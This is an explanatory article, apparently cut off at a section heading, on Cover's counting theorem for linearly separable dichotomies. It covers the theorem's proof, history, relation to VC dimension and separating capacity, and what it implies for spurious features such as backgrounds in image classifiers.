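# Cover's counting theorem and the linear separability of spurious features in high-dimensional data

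## Points, labels and spurious features

Cover's counting theorem in geometry gives the number of two-class labellings of a set of points that a flat boundary can reproduce, given the number of points and the number of dimensions. The information theorist Thomas Cover gave a proof in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and published the version that bears his name in 1965. The theorem implies that when there are many dimensions and few points, a flat boundary can reproduce almost any labelling, including one assigned at random.

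Image classifiers work on points in spaces with many thousands of dimensions. A classifier can label its training images correctly for a bad reason, such as responding to the field behind a cow and ignoring the cow. Researchers call the field a spurious feature. Cover's theorem matters to machine learning because it bears on whether high dimension alone is enough to let a classifier rely on such features.

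### From an image to a point

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. Writing all these numbers in a fixed order turns the image into a single list. The list is also a point, with the first number giving its position along the first axis, the second number its position along the second, and so on. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the image size for the photograph collection ImageNet as 224 by 224 pixels. An image of that size yields 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The algebra of distances and flat surfaces works there just as it does in two or three dimensions. Below, N is the number of points and d is the number of dimensions.

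A linear classifier multiplies each of the d numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the offset. The result is the score w·x + b, where x is the image, w the list of weights and b the offset, and the sign of the score determines the class. The points with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, which is a line when d is 2 and an ordinary plane when d is 3. The hyperplane separates the points that get one label from those that get the other.

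*Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), calculates class scores for a toy image of four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, with an offset of 1.1, and give a score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give 437.9, so the classifier labels the image "dog". If cats and dogs are the only classes, only the difference between the two scores matters. That difference is also a weighted sum plus an offset, so the boundary between the classes is a single hyperplane.

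To train the classifier, an engineer collects a training sample of labelled images and adjusts the weights until the classifier labels them well. The engineer then measures its errors on new data, meaning images that were not used to adjust the weights. This last step is necessary because a classifier, including a hyperplane, can label the training sample perfectly without having learned anything useful. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simpler example. It stores every training image and gives any image the label of the closest stored one. It makes no errors on the training sample, because each image is closest to itself, and it would make none even if someone had scrambled the labels beforehand.

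### Which labellings a hyperplane can realise

A dichotomy is one way of dividing a set of points into two labelled classes. Each point can go into either class, so N points have 2^N dichotomies. Ten points have 1,024, and a hundred have about 1.27 × 10^30. Swapping the two labels throughout gives a different dichotomy.

A dichotomy is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all points of one class on one side and all points of the other class on the other. In Cover's notation, there must be weights w and a threshold t such that w·x > t for every point of the first class and w·x < t for every point of the second. (The threshold is the offset with its sign reversed.)

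The standard example of failure needs only the four corners of a square, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Suppose first that only (1,1) belongs to the positive class, which is the logical function AND. A line just below that corner does the job. Now put (0,1) and (1,0) in the positive class and the other two corners in the negative class. This is XOR, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. A separating line would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t that satisfy four conditions:

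- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, for the two positive corners;
- 0 < t and w₁ + w₂ < t, for the two negative corners.

Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. But the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ < t, and t is positive, so w₁ + w₂ < 2t. These inequalities contradict each other, so no line separates the two XOR classes. Of the 16 dichotomies of the four corners, all but XOR and its reverse are linearly separable, which leaves 14.

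Any such count depends on two technical conditions. The first concerns where the hyperplane may lie. Separation is homogeneous if the hyperplane must pass through the origin, so that t = 0, and affine if it may lie anywhere. For example, if the points 1 and 2 on a number line have opposite labels, a cut at 1.5 separates them but a cut at 0 does not, so the dichotomy is separable only in the affine sense. Appending the number 1 to every point converts affine separation into homogeneous separation. The two points become (1,1) and (2,1) in the plane, and a line through the origin can now pass between them. The appended 1 turns the offset into one more weight, so affine separation in d dimensions is homogeneous separation in d + 1, as Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing*. The extra dimension matters a good deal in the plane but hardly matters for images, where it changes 150,528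 dimensions into 150,529.

The other condition, general position, excludes accidental alignments. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight dichotomies, and a line can realise any of them. If the three points lie on one line, only six can be realised, because no line can separate the middle point from both its neighbours. For homogeneous separation in d dimensions, general position means that every d of the points (or all of them, if there are fewer than d) are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others. For affine separation in the plane, it means that no three points lie on a line.

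The corners of the square meet this condition, so XOR fails because a line cannot realise every labelling of four points, not because the points are aligned. Any four points in general position in the plane have exactly 14 separable dichotomies, and Cover's theorem gives the corresponding number for every N and d.

Photographs are a harder case than the corners of a square because they occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of possible images. Pope and colleagues estimate that 26 to 43 variables are enough to describe how ImageNet photographs differ locally, although each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers.

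### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment about a neural network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach.

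The example of the cow on the beach comes from a real test. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a few photographs through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for cows on a beach were terms such as "no person" and "water". The test involved no camels, but *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues trained the cow and camel classifier, and the story often circulates in that form.

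The main experiment of Beery and colleagues is better evidence than a few photographs. They trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, at ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations. When every picture was cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new locations was still more than double. Scenery is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ from place to place.

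*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* cites a finding by DeGrave and colleagues that models trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on factors such as the source of the data rather than on disease in the lungs.

Each location, hospital or country in these examples is an environment, meaning a condition under which people collect data, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. An invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, is a property of the input whose relation to the label stays the same in all the environments considered. A spurious feature is associated with the label in the training data but need not be elsewhere. Deng and Jia (2022) express this distinction using conditional probability in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The probability of each label given the invariant features is the same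 in every environment, but its probability given the spurious features may change.

The definition allows a spurious correlation to be strong. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on green pasture and 90% in another, so a classifier that used the background would do well in both. The background can be identified as spurious because this percentage differs between environments. Their method, invariant risk minimization, tries to exploit this difference by looking for a description of the images on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training environment. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a recent paper on text, also assumes that spurious correlations vary between training environments while the task-relevant ones do not.

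*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) represents the cows and camels with synthetic images, each a list of numbers in two blocks. The first block describes the animal, with values near 0.01 for a cow and −0.01 for a camel. The second describes the background, with values near 1 for grass and −1 for sand, a signal a hundred times as large. Deleting the first block leaves only the spurious part of the image. Real photographs are harder to separate, so an experimenter has to cut the animal out of the picture or isolate the background some other way.

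If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background block separates the labels. If the background is recorded as a single number, grass or sand, one cow on sand is enough to prevent this. But a real background consists of thousands of numbers, which also capture details that differ from one stretch of sand to another, such as shadows and footprints. A hyperplane in a space of many dimensions may be able to use these details to put that cow on the correct side.

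### Two meanings of "spurious"

The word "spurious" covers two kinds of bad reason for a classification. The cow on sand illustrates one kind, because the link between cows and grass is a real regularity in the source of the photographs. It will hold in the next thousand pictures from the same farms and fails only when the pictures come from somewhere else. The other kind is a coincidence of a finite sample, such as the link between one particular cow and one particular shadow, which is useless even for the next picture from the same farm.

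When each image contains so many numbers, many of them will match the labels by chance. There are 252 ways to assign five "cow" labels and five "camel" labels to ten photographs. If we pick one of these at random, the chance that the five "cows" have either the five highest or the five lowest values of a given number, such as the amount of red in the top left pixel, is 2 in 252. With 150,528 numbers per photograph, an average of about 1,200 numbers, somewhat fewer if there are ties, will each separate the ten photographs perfectly by label. A threshold on a single number is a hyperplane, and hyperplanes that combine many numbers have far more freedom. If a coin toss labels an eleventh photograph, each of these 1,200 or so thresholds has a 50% chance of classifying it correctly.

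Deng and Jia drew random points in spaces of 100 to 10,000 dimensions, with as many points as dimensions, gave them random labels and trained a linear classifier on them. In 100 runs, the classifier always reached zero training error, even though the data had no pattern to learn.

Chance separation exists only because the data have many dimensions relative to the number of points. Systematic separation rests on a real difference between the distributions of the two classes, so it carries over to new data from the same source. It may be impossible to tell from the training sample alone which of the two has occurred. Finite samples also cause trouble for invariant features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that a predictor that is invariant across whole populations may not be invariant across samples drawn from them.

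If someone removes the animal from every photograph and keeps only the background, a hyperplane may still be able to divide the photographs into cows and camels. Deng and Jia said that this is possible for high-dimensional data such as images, and concluded that learning methods then have no way to distinguish the spurious features from the invariant ones. Whether they are right depends on how many points there are, how the points lie in the space, and what "can be separated" is taken to imply.

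## Cover's counting theorem and its proof

For N points in general position in d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can realise exactly C(N, d) dichotomies, where

C(N, d) = 2 × [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1)].

Here binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, which is zero when k is larger than n. The formula depends on N and d but not on the points' coordinates, so a tight cluster has as many separable dichotomies as a widely scattered set of the same size and dimension, provided both are in general position.

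Affine separation adds one dimension, so the count is C(N, d+1) and the last term of the sum becomes binom(N−1, d). The matching condition of general position is that no three points lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on, up to no d + 1 points on a hyperplane. Cover spelled out this condition in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (1967).

The homogeneous counts for small cases are:

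| N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |

In one dimension the only choice is which side of the origin counts as positive, so there are two separable dichotomies for any number of points. In two dimensions, a line that makes a full turn about the origin passes over each point twice and changes one label each time, which gives 2N dichotomies. The core of the proof is the rule that every entry below the top row is the sum of the entry directly above it and that entry's left-hand neighbour (taken as zero in the first column). For example, the 14 is 8 + 6.

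### Adding one point at a time

Cover's 1964 proof builds the set one point at a time. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2019) and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) give short modern versions.

For any separable dichotomy of N points, some weight vector w gives a positive score w·x to every point x in one class and a negative score to every point in the other. Suppose we add a point y, with all N + 1 points in general position. The same hyperplane still separates the classes if y joins the positive class when w·y is positive, or the negative class when w·y is negative. For some dichotomies, y can join either class, because another separating hyperplane puts it on the other side.

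The new point y can join either class exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through it. Suppose that w separates the N points and that w·y = 0. For a small enough ε > 0, replacing w with w + εy gives y the positive score ε(y·y) without changing the sign of any other score. Replacing w with w − εy instead gives y a negative score, again without changing the other signs.

Conversely, suppose that y can join either class. Then there are weights u that separate the N points and give y a positive score a, and weights v that separate them in the same way and give y a negative score −b. The combination bu + av gives y the score ba − ab = 0. It still separates the N points, because a and b are positive, so two positive scores combine into a positive one and two negative scores into a negative one. Its hyperplane passes through y. (Cover argued from continuity: as the weights move from u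 to v, the score of y must cross zero somewhere.)

Deleting the new point y from a separable dichotomy of the N + 1 points leaves a separable dichotomy of the first N. Let M be the number of dichotomies of the first N points that a hyperplane through y can realise. Each of these M extends to two separable dichotomies of the N + 1 points, and each of the others extends to one, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + M.

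If a hyperplane passes through the origin and y, its weight vector w is orthogonal to y. Each point x is the sum of a part along y and a part x′ orthogonal to y. The part along y adds nothing to the score, so w·x = w·x′. The projections x′ lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions, so M is the number of dichotomies of these N projections that a hyperplane through the origin of that space can realise.

The shadows are again in general position. If d − 1 of them satisfied a linear relation, the same combination of the original points would be a multiple of y. Those d − 1 points and y would then be d linearly dependent points, which the assumption rules out. Hence M = C(N, d−1), and

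C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Two boundary values complete the proof. A single point can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2 for every d ≥ 1. In zero dimensions every score is zero, so no labeling is separable and C(N, 0) = 0.

Rotondo and colleagues explain the binomial coefficients by following the recursion backwards. It takes N − 1 steps to get from N points to one, and at each step the dimension either stays the same or drops by one. There are binom(N−1, k) routes with exactly k drops. Each ends at C(1, d−k), which is 2 if k is at most d − 1 and zero otherwise. Adding up these values over all routes gives the formula. Orhan derives it by repeated substitution, which produces the coefficients 1, 2, 1, then 1, 3, 3, 1, and so on through the rows of Pascal's triangle.

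### The four corners of the square

The corners (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) illustrate the recursion. For a line anywhere in the plane, the formula gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

A line can realise all eight dichotomies of the three corners other than (1,1). Adding (1,1) gives one more dichotomy for each of these eight that a line through (1,1) can realise. Seen from (1,1), the other corners appear in the order (0,1), (0,0), (1,0), and a line through (1,1) can divide this sequence in at most one place. It can keep all three corners together, split off (0,1), or split off (1,0), and each of these allows two ways of assigning the labels. This gives six more dichotomies, so a line can realise 8 + 6 = 14 dichotomies of the four corners.

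The remaining two dichotomies give (0,0) the opposite label from both of its neighbours, and each has only one linearly separable extension. If (0,0) is negative and its neighbours are positive, (1,1) must also be positive, because making it negative would give XOR, which is not linearly separable. Swapping all the labels gives the other case, in which the excluded labelling is the reverse of XOR.

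### Points on a curve

For one special arrangement it is possible to count the separable dichotomies without any recursion. The moment curve in d dimensions consists of the points (t, t², …, t^d) for all numbers t. In the plane it is a parabola. Place N points on the curve at increasing values of t. An affine hyperplane gives the point at t the score

b + w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_d t^d,

which is a polynomial of degree at most d. A polynomial of this degree has at most d roots unless it is zero everywhere, so a hyperplane meets the curve in at most d places. When it crosses the curve at d places, it cuts the curve into d + 1 intervals that lie alternately on its two sides, as *Generating k-Facets by Induction on the Dimension* (2011) describes. Someone who walked along the curve from the first point to the last would therefore see the label change at most d times.

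Any labelling with at most d changes is also separable. Wherever the label changes between two neighbouring points, we pick a value s between them and form the factor (t − s). The product of these factors is a polynomial of degree at most d that changes sign exactly at the chosen values. Its coefficients give the offset and weights of a separating hyperplane, with all signs reversed if the labels come out swapped.

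There are N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points, so there are binom(N−1, k) ways to place k changes, and the first point can have either label. Summing over k from 0 to d gives

2 × [binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d)],

which is the affine formula. On the moment curve each term has a meaning of its own: 2 × binom(N−1, k) is the number of labellings with exactly k changes. Ten points on a parabola have 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 separable dichotomies out of 1,024. Four points have 14, and the two missing ones are those whose labels alternate, plus-minus-plus-minus and its reverse. Four points on a parabola form a quadrilateral, and alternating labels give opposite corners the same label, so this is XOR again.

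Distinct points on the moment curve are in general position, because a hyperplane meets the curve only at the roots of a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and so cannot contain d + 1 of them. If the number of linearly separable labelings is the same for all sets of N points in general position, we can therefore find the formula by counting the labelings for N points on the curve.

### Why the positions do not matter

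The recursion proves this formally by reducing the count for N + 1 points to two counts for N points, and so on down to a single point, which can have either label wherever it lies. But the points' positions affect which dichotomies are separable. Cover noted the same about a related problem, the number of orders in which a weighted sum can rank n points. Four points in the plane have 12 such orders out of 24, whether they form a quadrangle or a triangle with a point inside. Any point of the quadrangle can come first, but the point inside the triangle never can.

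Dichotomies behave in the same way. Let a, b and c be the corners of a triangle and p a point inside it. No line can separate p from the three corners, so that dichotomy and its reverse are the two missing ones. If p moves out across the side between a and b, a line can separate it from the corners, but no line can separate p and c from a and b, because the segment from p to c crosses the segment from a to b. The count is 14 before and after the crossing. When p lies on the side, both pairs of dichotomies are impossible and the count is 12.

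One can therefore choose positions to suit a particular family of labellings. If the points can be ordered so that no labelling in the family changes more than d times, placing them on the moment curve in that order makes every labelling in the family separable. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives a result of this kind for tables of plus and minus signs in which each column is a labelling. The sign rank of a table is the smallest dimension in which hyperplanes through the origin can realise every column. It is at most one more than the largest number of sign changes in a column.

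### When points line up

Without general position, a set of points has fewer separable dichotomies. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states the affine formula as an upper bound for any set of points. The bound holds because a separable dichotomy stays separable if the points are moved slightly enough. Moving a set into general position this way therefore keeps all its separable dichotomies and may add others.

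Duplicate points are the simplest violation of general position. Two copies of the same point always get the same score, so they cannot have different labels, and the number of separable labellings is the same as for the set with one copy removed. If a photograph occurs twice in a training sample, once labelled "cow" and once "camel", no hyperplane separates the sample in any number of dimensions. But if two photographs differ in even one pixel value, a hyperplane can separate them. General position rules out only exact alignment, so nearly aligned points can still satisfy it.

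Points on a common line are a more drastic case. A hyperplane that does not contain the line crosses it at most once, so it can only separate the points on one side of the crossing from those on the other. A hundred points on a line therefore have 200 separable dichotomies, whether the line lies in a plane or in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If all the points lie in a smaller subspace but are in general position within it, the theorem still holds with the dimension of the subspace in place of d, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out.

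Many sets fall between these cases, with alignments among some of their points but not others. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) bounds the count for homogeneous separation using two numbers. The rank r is the dimension of the subspace that the points span. The Kruskal rank s is the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s and r are equal and positive, the count is C(N, s). If s is positive but smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(N, s) and C(N, r). For example, four points in the plane with three on a line have s = 2 and r = 3 after a 1 is appended to each point. The bounds are then 8 and 14, and the count is 12. The lower bound can be very weak, since a single duplicate point reduces s to 1 and the bound to 2, although the true count may be enormous.

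Häberle and Bölcskei also restate an exact formula for hyperplane arrangements, which works for any set of points that excludes the origin. To apply it to the points, subtract the rank of each subset, including the empty one, from its size. The count is the number of subsets for which this difference is even minus the number for which it is odd. For the corners of the square, only the full set, with size 4 and rank 3, has an odd difference, so the count is 15 − 1 = 14. If three of the four points lie on a line, that triple also has an odd difference, and the count is 14 − 2 = 12. But N points have 2^N subsets, so checking them all is impractical for a training sample of any realistic size.

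### From regions of space to threshold units

The formula is much older than pattern recognition. It was first used to count the regions into which hyperplanes through the origin divide a space, a problem that becomes Cover's when points and weights exchange roles. A list of d weights is a point in a d-dimensional space, where each data point x defines the hyperplane of weights w for which w·x = 0. Two lists of weights produce the same dichotomy if they lie on the same side of every such hyperplane. The separable dichotomies therefore correspond one to one to the regions into which the N hyperplanes divide the space. For instance, three lines through the origin divide the plane into six regions, and C(3, 2) = 6.

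Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit Jakob Steiner with counting these regions in two and three dimensions, in 1826, and Ludwig Schläfli with the general case. Schläfli's argument, which Cover sketched in 1964, adds a new hyperplane to the existing N. The old hyperplanes cut the new one into C(N, d−1) pieces, and each piece divides one of the old regions in two, which gives the same recursion.

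In the affine counterpart, N points in d dimensions become N hyperplanes that need not share a common point. According to *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023), the number of affinely separable dichotomies is the number of regions plus the number of bounded regions. Each bounded region counts twice because the reverse of its dichotomy has no region of its own. Four lines in general position divide the plane into 11 regions, three of them bounded, which again gives 11 + 3 = 14 dichotomies.

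J. G. Wendel arrived at the formula in 1962 when he calculated the probability that N random points on a sphere all lie in some hemisphere, meaning on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. Cover and Efron explain how this probability follows from Schläfli's count. If the distribution is symmetric about the origin, replacing any of the points by its opposite leaves the probabilities unchanged, so all 2^N choices of sign are equally likely. C(N, d) of these choices put all the points in some hemisphere, so the probability is C(N, d)/2^N. For four points on an ordinary sphere, it is 14/16, or 7/8.

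Around the same time, engineers were studying linear threshold units, devices that work as linear classifiers. Cover names Winder, Cameron, Joseph, and the trio of Perkins, Whitmore and Willis as having stressed that the theorem counts the dichotomies such a unit can realise. He wrote that all of them used some variant of Schläfli's proof. When the inputs are binary, the points are the corners of a cube. In three or more dimensions these are not in general position, because each face of an ordinary cube has four corners in one plane, so the formula gives only an upper bound. For three binary inputs the bound is 128 of the 256 dichotomies, and the true number is 104.

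The formula was already known when Cover wrote about it. In the abstract of *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), the paper usually cited for the theorem, he describes his method as the direct application of a classical theorem. His own contributions were the proof that adds a point to a dichotomy and the applications of the result. He extended the count to families of curved surfaces and confirmed Koford's conjecture that a random labelling of 2d points is separable with probability one half. He also calculated how often the training points leave the label of a new point undetermined.

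### Relation to the VC dimension

Learning theorists usually measure a classifier's flexibility by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest N for which the classifier can realise all 2^N dichotomies of at least one set of N points. For hyperplanes it follows from Cover's formula. When N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient from binom(N−1, 0) to binom(N−1, N−1). These add up to 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) = 2^N. When N is d + 1, the last coefficient, 1, drops out of the sum and the count is 2^N − 2. Points that are not in general position allow no more dichotomies than points that are. The VC dimension is therefore d for hyperplanes through the origin and d + 1 for affine ones, so it is three for lines in the plane.

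Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, which in general position is unique up to scale and has no zero coefficients. The two dichotomies lost at d + 1 points are the one that labels each point with the sign of its coefficient and the one with all those labels reversed. If a hyperplane separated the first, each point's score would have the same sign as its coefficient, so the sum of coefficients times scores would be positive. But the relation forces this sum to be zero. The same contradiction rules out the reversed labels. For the corners of the square, the relation is (0,0) − (1,0) − (0,1) + (1,1) = 0, which still holds after a 1 is appended to each point. Its signs group opposite corners together, as XOR does.

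The VC dimension gives the number of points beyond which hyperplanes can no longer realise every dichotomy, but not how many dichotomies they fail to realise. In 100 dimensions, hyperplanes through the origin can realise every dichotomy of 100 points in general position, and all but two of the roughly 2.5 × 10^30 dichotomies of 101 such points. Häberle and Bölcskei contrast the VC dimension, which requires only that some suitable set of points exists, with the separating capacity, which concerns the majority of dichotomies for almost all sets. The separating capacity in d dimensions is 2d, about twice the VC dimension. When the number of points lies between the two, a random labelling is still more likely than not to be separable.

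## How the chance of separation depends on dimension and sample size

Dividing Cover's count by the number of dichotomies gives a probability. If N fair coin tosses assign the labels to N points in general position, a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes with probability

P(N, d) = C(N, d)/2^N = [binom(N−1, 0) + … + binom(N−1, d−1)] / 2^(N−1).

Twenty points have 1,048,576 dichotomies. The separable share depends on the dimension as follows:

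| d | Separable dichotomies of 20 points | P(20, d) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,072 | 0.0096 |
| 8 | 188,368 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 524,288 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 860,208 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 1,038,504 | 0.990 |
| 19 | 1,048,574 | 0.999998 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

For 20 points, increasing the dimension from 5 to 15 raises the chance of separation from about 1% to about 99%. The table is symmetric because the probabilities for d and N − d add up to 1. For affine separation, d + 1 replaces d, so the chance for 20 points reaches one half in 9 dimensions.

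### What has to be random

Only the labels need to be random. The points can be photographs, or anything else in general position, as long as the labels don't depend on where the points lie. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) notes that points drawn from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, so the probability of separation is the same for every draw.

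Cover gave two conditions under which the probability of separation is still P(N, d) when the labels are fixed and only the points vary. The distribution of the points must give zero probability to every hyperplane through the origin, and it must give any region the same probability as its mirror image through the origin. If the labels are +1 and −1, a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes exactly when all the points, each multiplied by its label, lie on one side of it. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) uses this step for Gaussian points. Under the mirror condition, the multiplied points have the same distribution as the original ones, so Wendel's result about points in a hemisphere gives the probability for any fixed labelling.

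Raw images fail the mirror condition because pixel values are never negative. If every weight is 1, every image that is not completely black gets a positive score, so the labelling that puts all the images in one class is separable however many there are. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) restates Wagner and Welzl's more general result that independent points from one continuous distribution are least likely to lie in a common half-space when the distribution is symmetric. Without symmetry, the one-class labelling is therefore separable with probability at least P(N, d). The average over all 2^N labellings is still P(N, d), so if the one-class labelling has a higher probability, at least one other labelling has a lower one.

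Affine separation breaks the symmetry even for Gaussian points, because the appended coordinate is always 1. For three random points on a line, a random labelling is separable with probability 6/8. A labelling with a single class is always separable, but one that sets a particular point against the other two is separable only if that point does not land in the middle, which has probability 2/3. (The average over all labellings is 2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 2/3 = 6/8.) So P(N, d) is safe to use for random labels, but using it for a particular labelling needs an extra argument.

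For some distributions on a grid, failures of general position have little effect on the chance of separation. If each coordinate of each point is +1 or −1 with equal probability, some sets of d points may well be linearly dependent. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that, for a class of distributions with independent, symmetric coordinates, such dependencies change the probability of separation only by an exponentially small amount.

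### Tossing a coin for each new point

The recursion in Cover's proof, C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), becomes a rule about coins when both sides are divided by 2^(N+1):

P(N+1, d) = ½ P(N, d) + ½ P(N, d−1).

Start with one point and d dimensions, and toss a coin for each further point. Tails costs nothing and heads uses up one dimension. The chance that at least one dimension is left after N − 1 tosses is P(N, d). In other words, P(N, d) is the probability of fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses, which is also what the sum of binomial coefficients amounts to. (No dimension really disappears when a point arrives. The two processes merely have the same probabilities.)

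With N ≤ d there are at most d − 1 tosses, so d heads are impossible and separation is certain. Deng and Jia used as many random points as dimensions, the most this range allows, so zero training error was possible whatever the labels. With N = 2d there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at least d times. Each is equally likely to do so, so the probability of fewer than d heads, and therefore of separation, is exactly one half.

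Separation stays close to certain for most of the range between d and 2d points. In 100 dimensions, about one labelling in 56,000 is not separable at 150 points. Beyond 2d points the probability falls sharply, and at 300 points fewer than 3 labellings in a billion are separable.

Cover also considered randomly labelled points that arrive one at a time. The largest number that remain linearly separable follows a negative binomial distribution, the same as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get d heads. Its mean is 2d and its standard deviation is √(2d). Cover took 2d as the natural definition of separating capacity, or two patterns per adjustable weight. For an affine classifier, the capacity is 2(d + 1).

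### Why the transition is sharp

The number of heads in N − 1 tosses has mean (N − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(N − 1)/2, and for large N it follows a bell curve closely. Separation requires at most d − 1 heads. Putting the cut-off halfway between d − 1 and d, its distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is

(d − ½ − (N − 1)/2) / (√(N − 1)/2) = (2d − N)/√(N − 1).

For large N the difference between N − 1 and N under the root is negligible, so

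P(N, d) ≈ Φ((2d − N)/√N),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Orhan derives an equivalent formula. It is already usable for small samples: for 20 points in 5 dimensions it gives 0.013, against the exact 0.0096.

Φ is 0.99 at 2.33 and 0.01 at −2.33, so the probability of separation falls from 99% to 1% as N increases from about 2.33√N below 2d to about 2.33√N above it.

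| d | N for 99% | N for 50% | N for 1% | Range of the load N/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 200 | 236 | 1.70 to 2.36 |
| 10,000 | 19,674 | 20,000 | 20,332 | 1.97 to 2.03 |

When the number of dimensions increases a hundredfold, the capacity also increases a hundredfold, but the transition spans only ten times as many points, so it is ten times narrower relative to the capacity. At a load of 1.9, a hyperplane separates 77% of labellings in 100 dimensions and all but about two in ten trillion in 10,000 dimensions. As the dimension grows, the curve of probability against load approaches a step that drops from 1 to 0 at a load of 2, as the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes.

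Papageorgiou and colleagues also give bounds that hold for finite samples. In the affine case, if d is at most (1 − ε)(N − 1)/2 for some fixed ε > 0, the probability of separation is at most exp(−ε²(N − 1)/4). If d is at least (1 + ε)(N − 1)/2, the probability of failure is at most exp(−ε²(N − 1)/(4 + 2ε)). Close to the capacity, ε has to be small, so both bounds are near 1 and give almost no information. For 32 points in 15 dimensions, the formula Papageorgiou and colleagues use gives a probability of separation of exactly one half, since 2(d + 1) = 32. Yet in discussing a simulation with 32 points, they expect separation to be exponentially unlikely whenever d is below 15.5.

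### Almost every labelling, but not every one

A hyperplane can separate points in every possible way only up to d points, or d + 1 in the affine case, but people often quote Cover's theorem as if this held up to 2d. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (Levin, 2026), a paper on circuits built from threshold units, contains a milder version of this error. Levin writes "almost any", which is correct below the capacity of 2d points, but applies it to all N up to and including 2d. He describes the separable fraction as approaching 1 throughout that range, and claims that a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions can separate virtually any configuration of up to 2,000 points.

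In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate half of the labellings of 2,000 points, and the fraction is one half at N = 2d in any number of dimensions. The fraction approaches 1 as d grows if the ratio N/d is fixed below 2. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 98.9% for 1,900 points, and for 1,800 points it includes all but about one in a million labellings. Levin's printed formula also counts only hyperplanes through the origin. It gives 8 for four points in the plane, although the paper correctly states that a threshold unit can compute 14 two-input logic functions. This second discrepancy barely matters in 1,000 dimensions.

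For 150 points in 100 dimensions, only one labelling in 56,000 is not linearly separable, but that still amounts to about 2.5 × 10^40 labellings. A high probability of separation for random labels also does not guarantee that a labelling chosen for a reason is separable. For example, no hyperplane can separate alternating labels for 150 points on the moment curve in 100 dimensions, because the labels change more than 100 times along the curve and a hyperplane can cross it at most 100 times.

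Labels that follow the structure of the data can be linearly separable even when the number of points is far above the capacity of 2d, where random labels almost never are. For example, a million points in two well-separated clusters are linearly separable, even in the plane, if the labels match the clusters.

### Cutting off one point from very many

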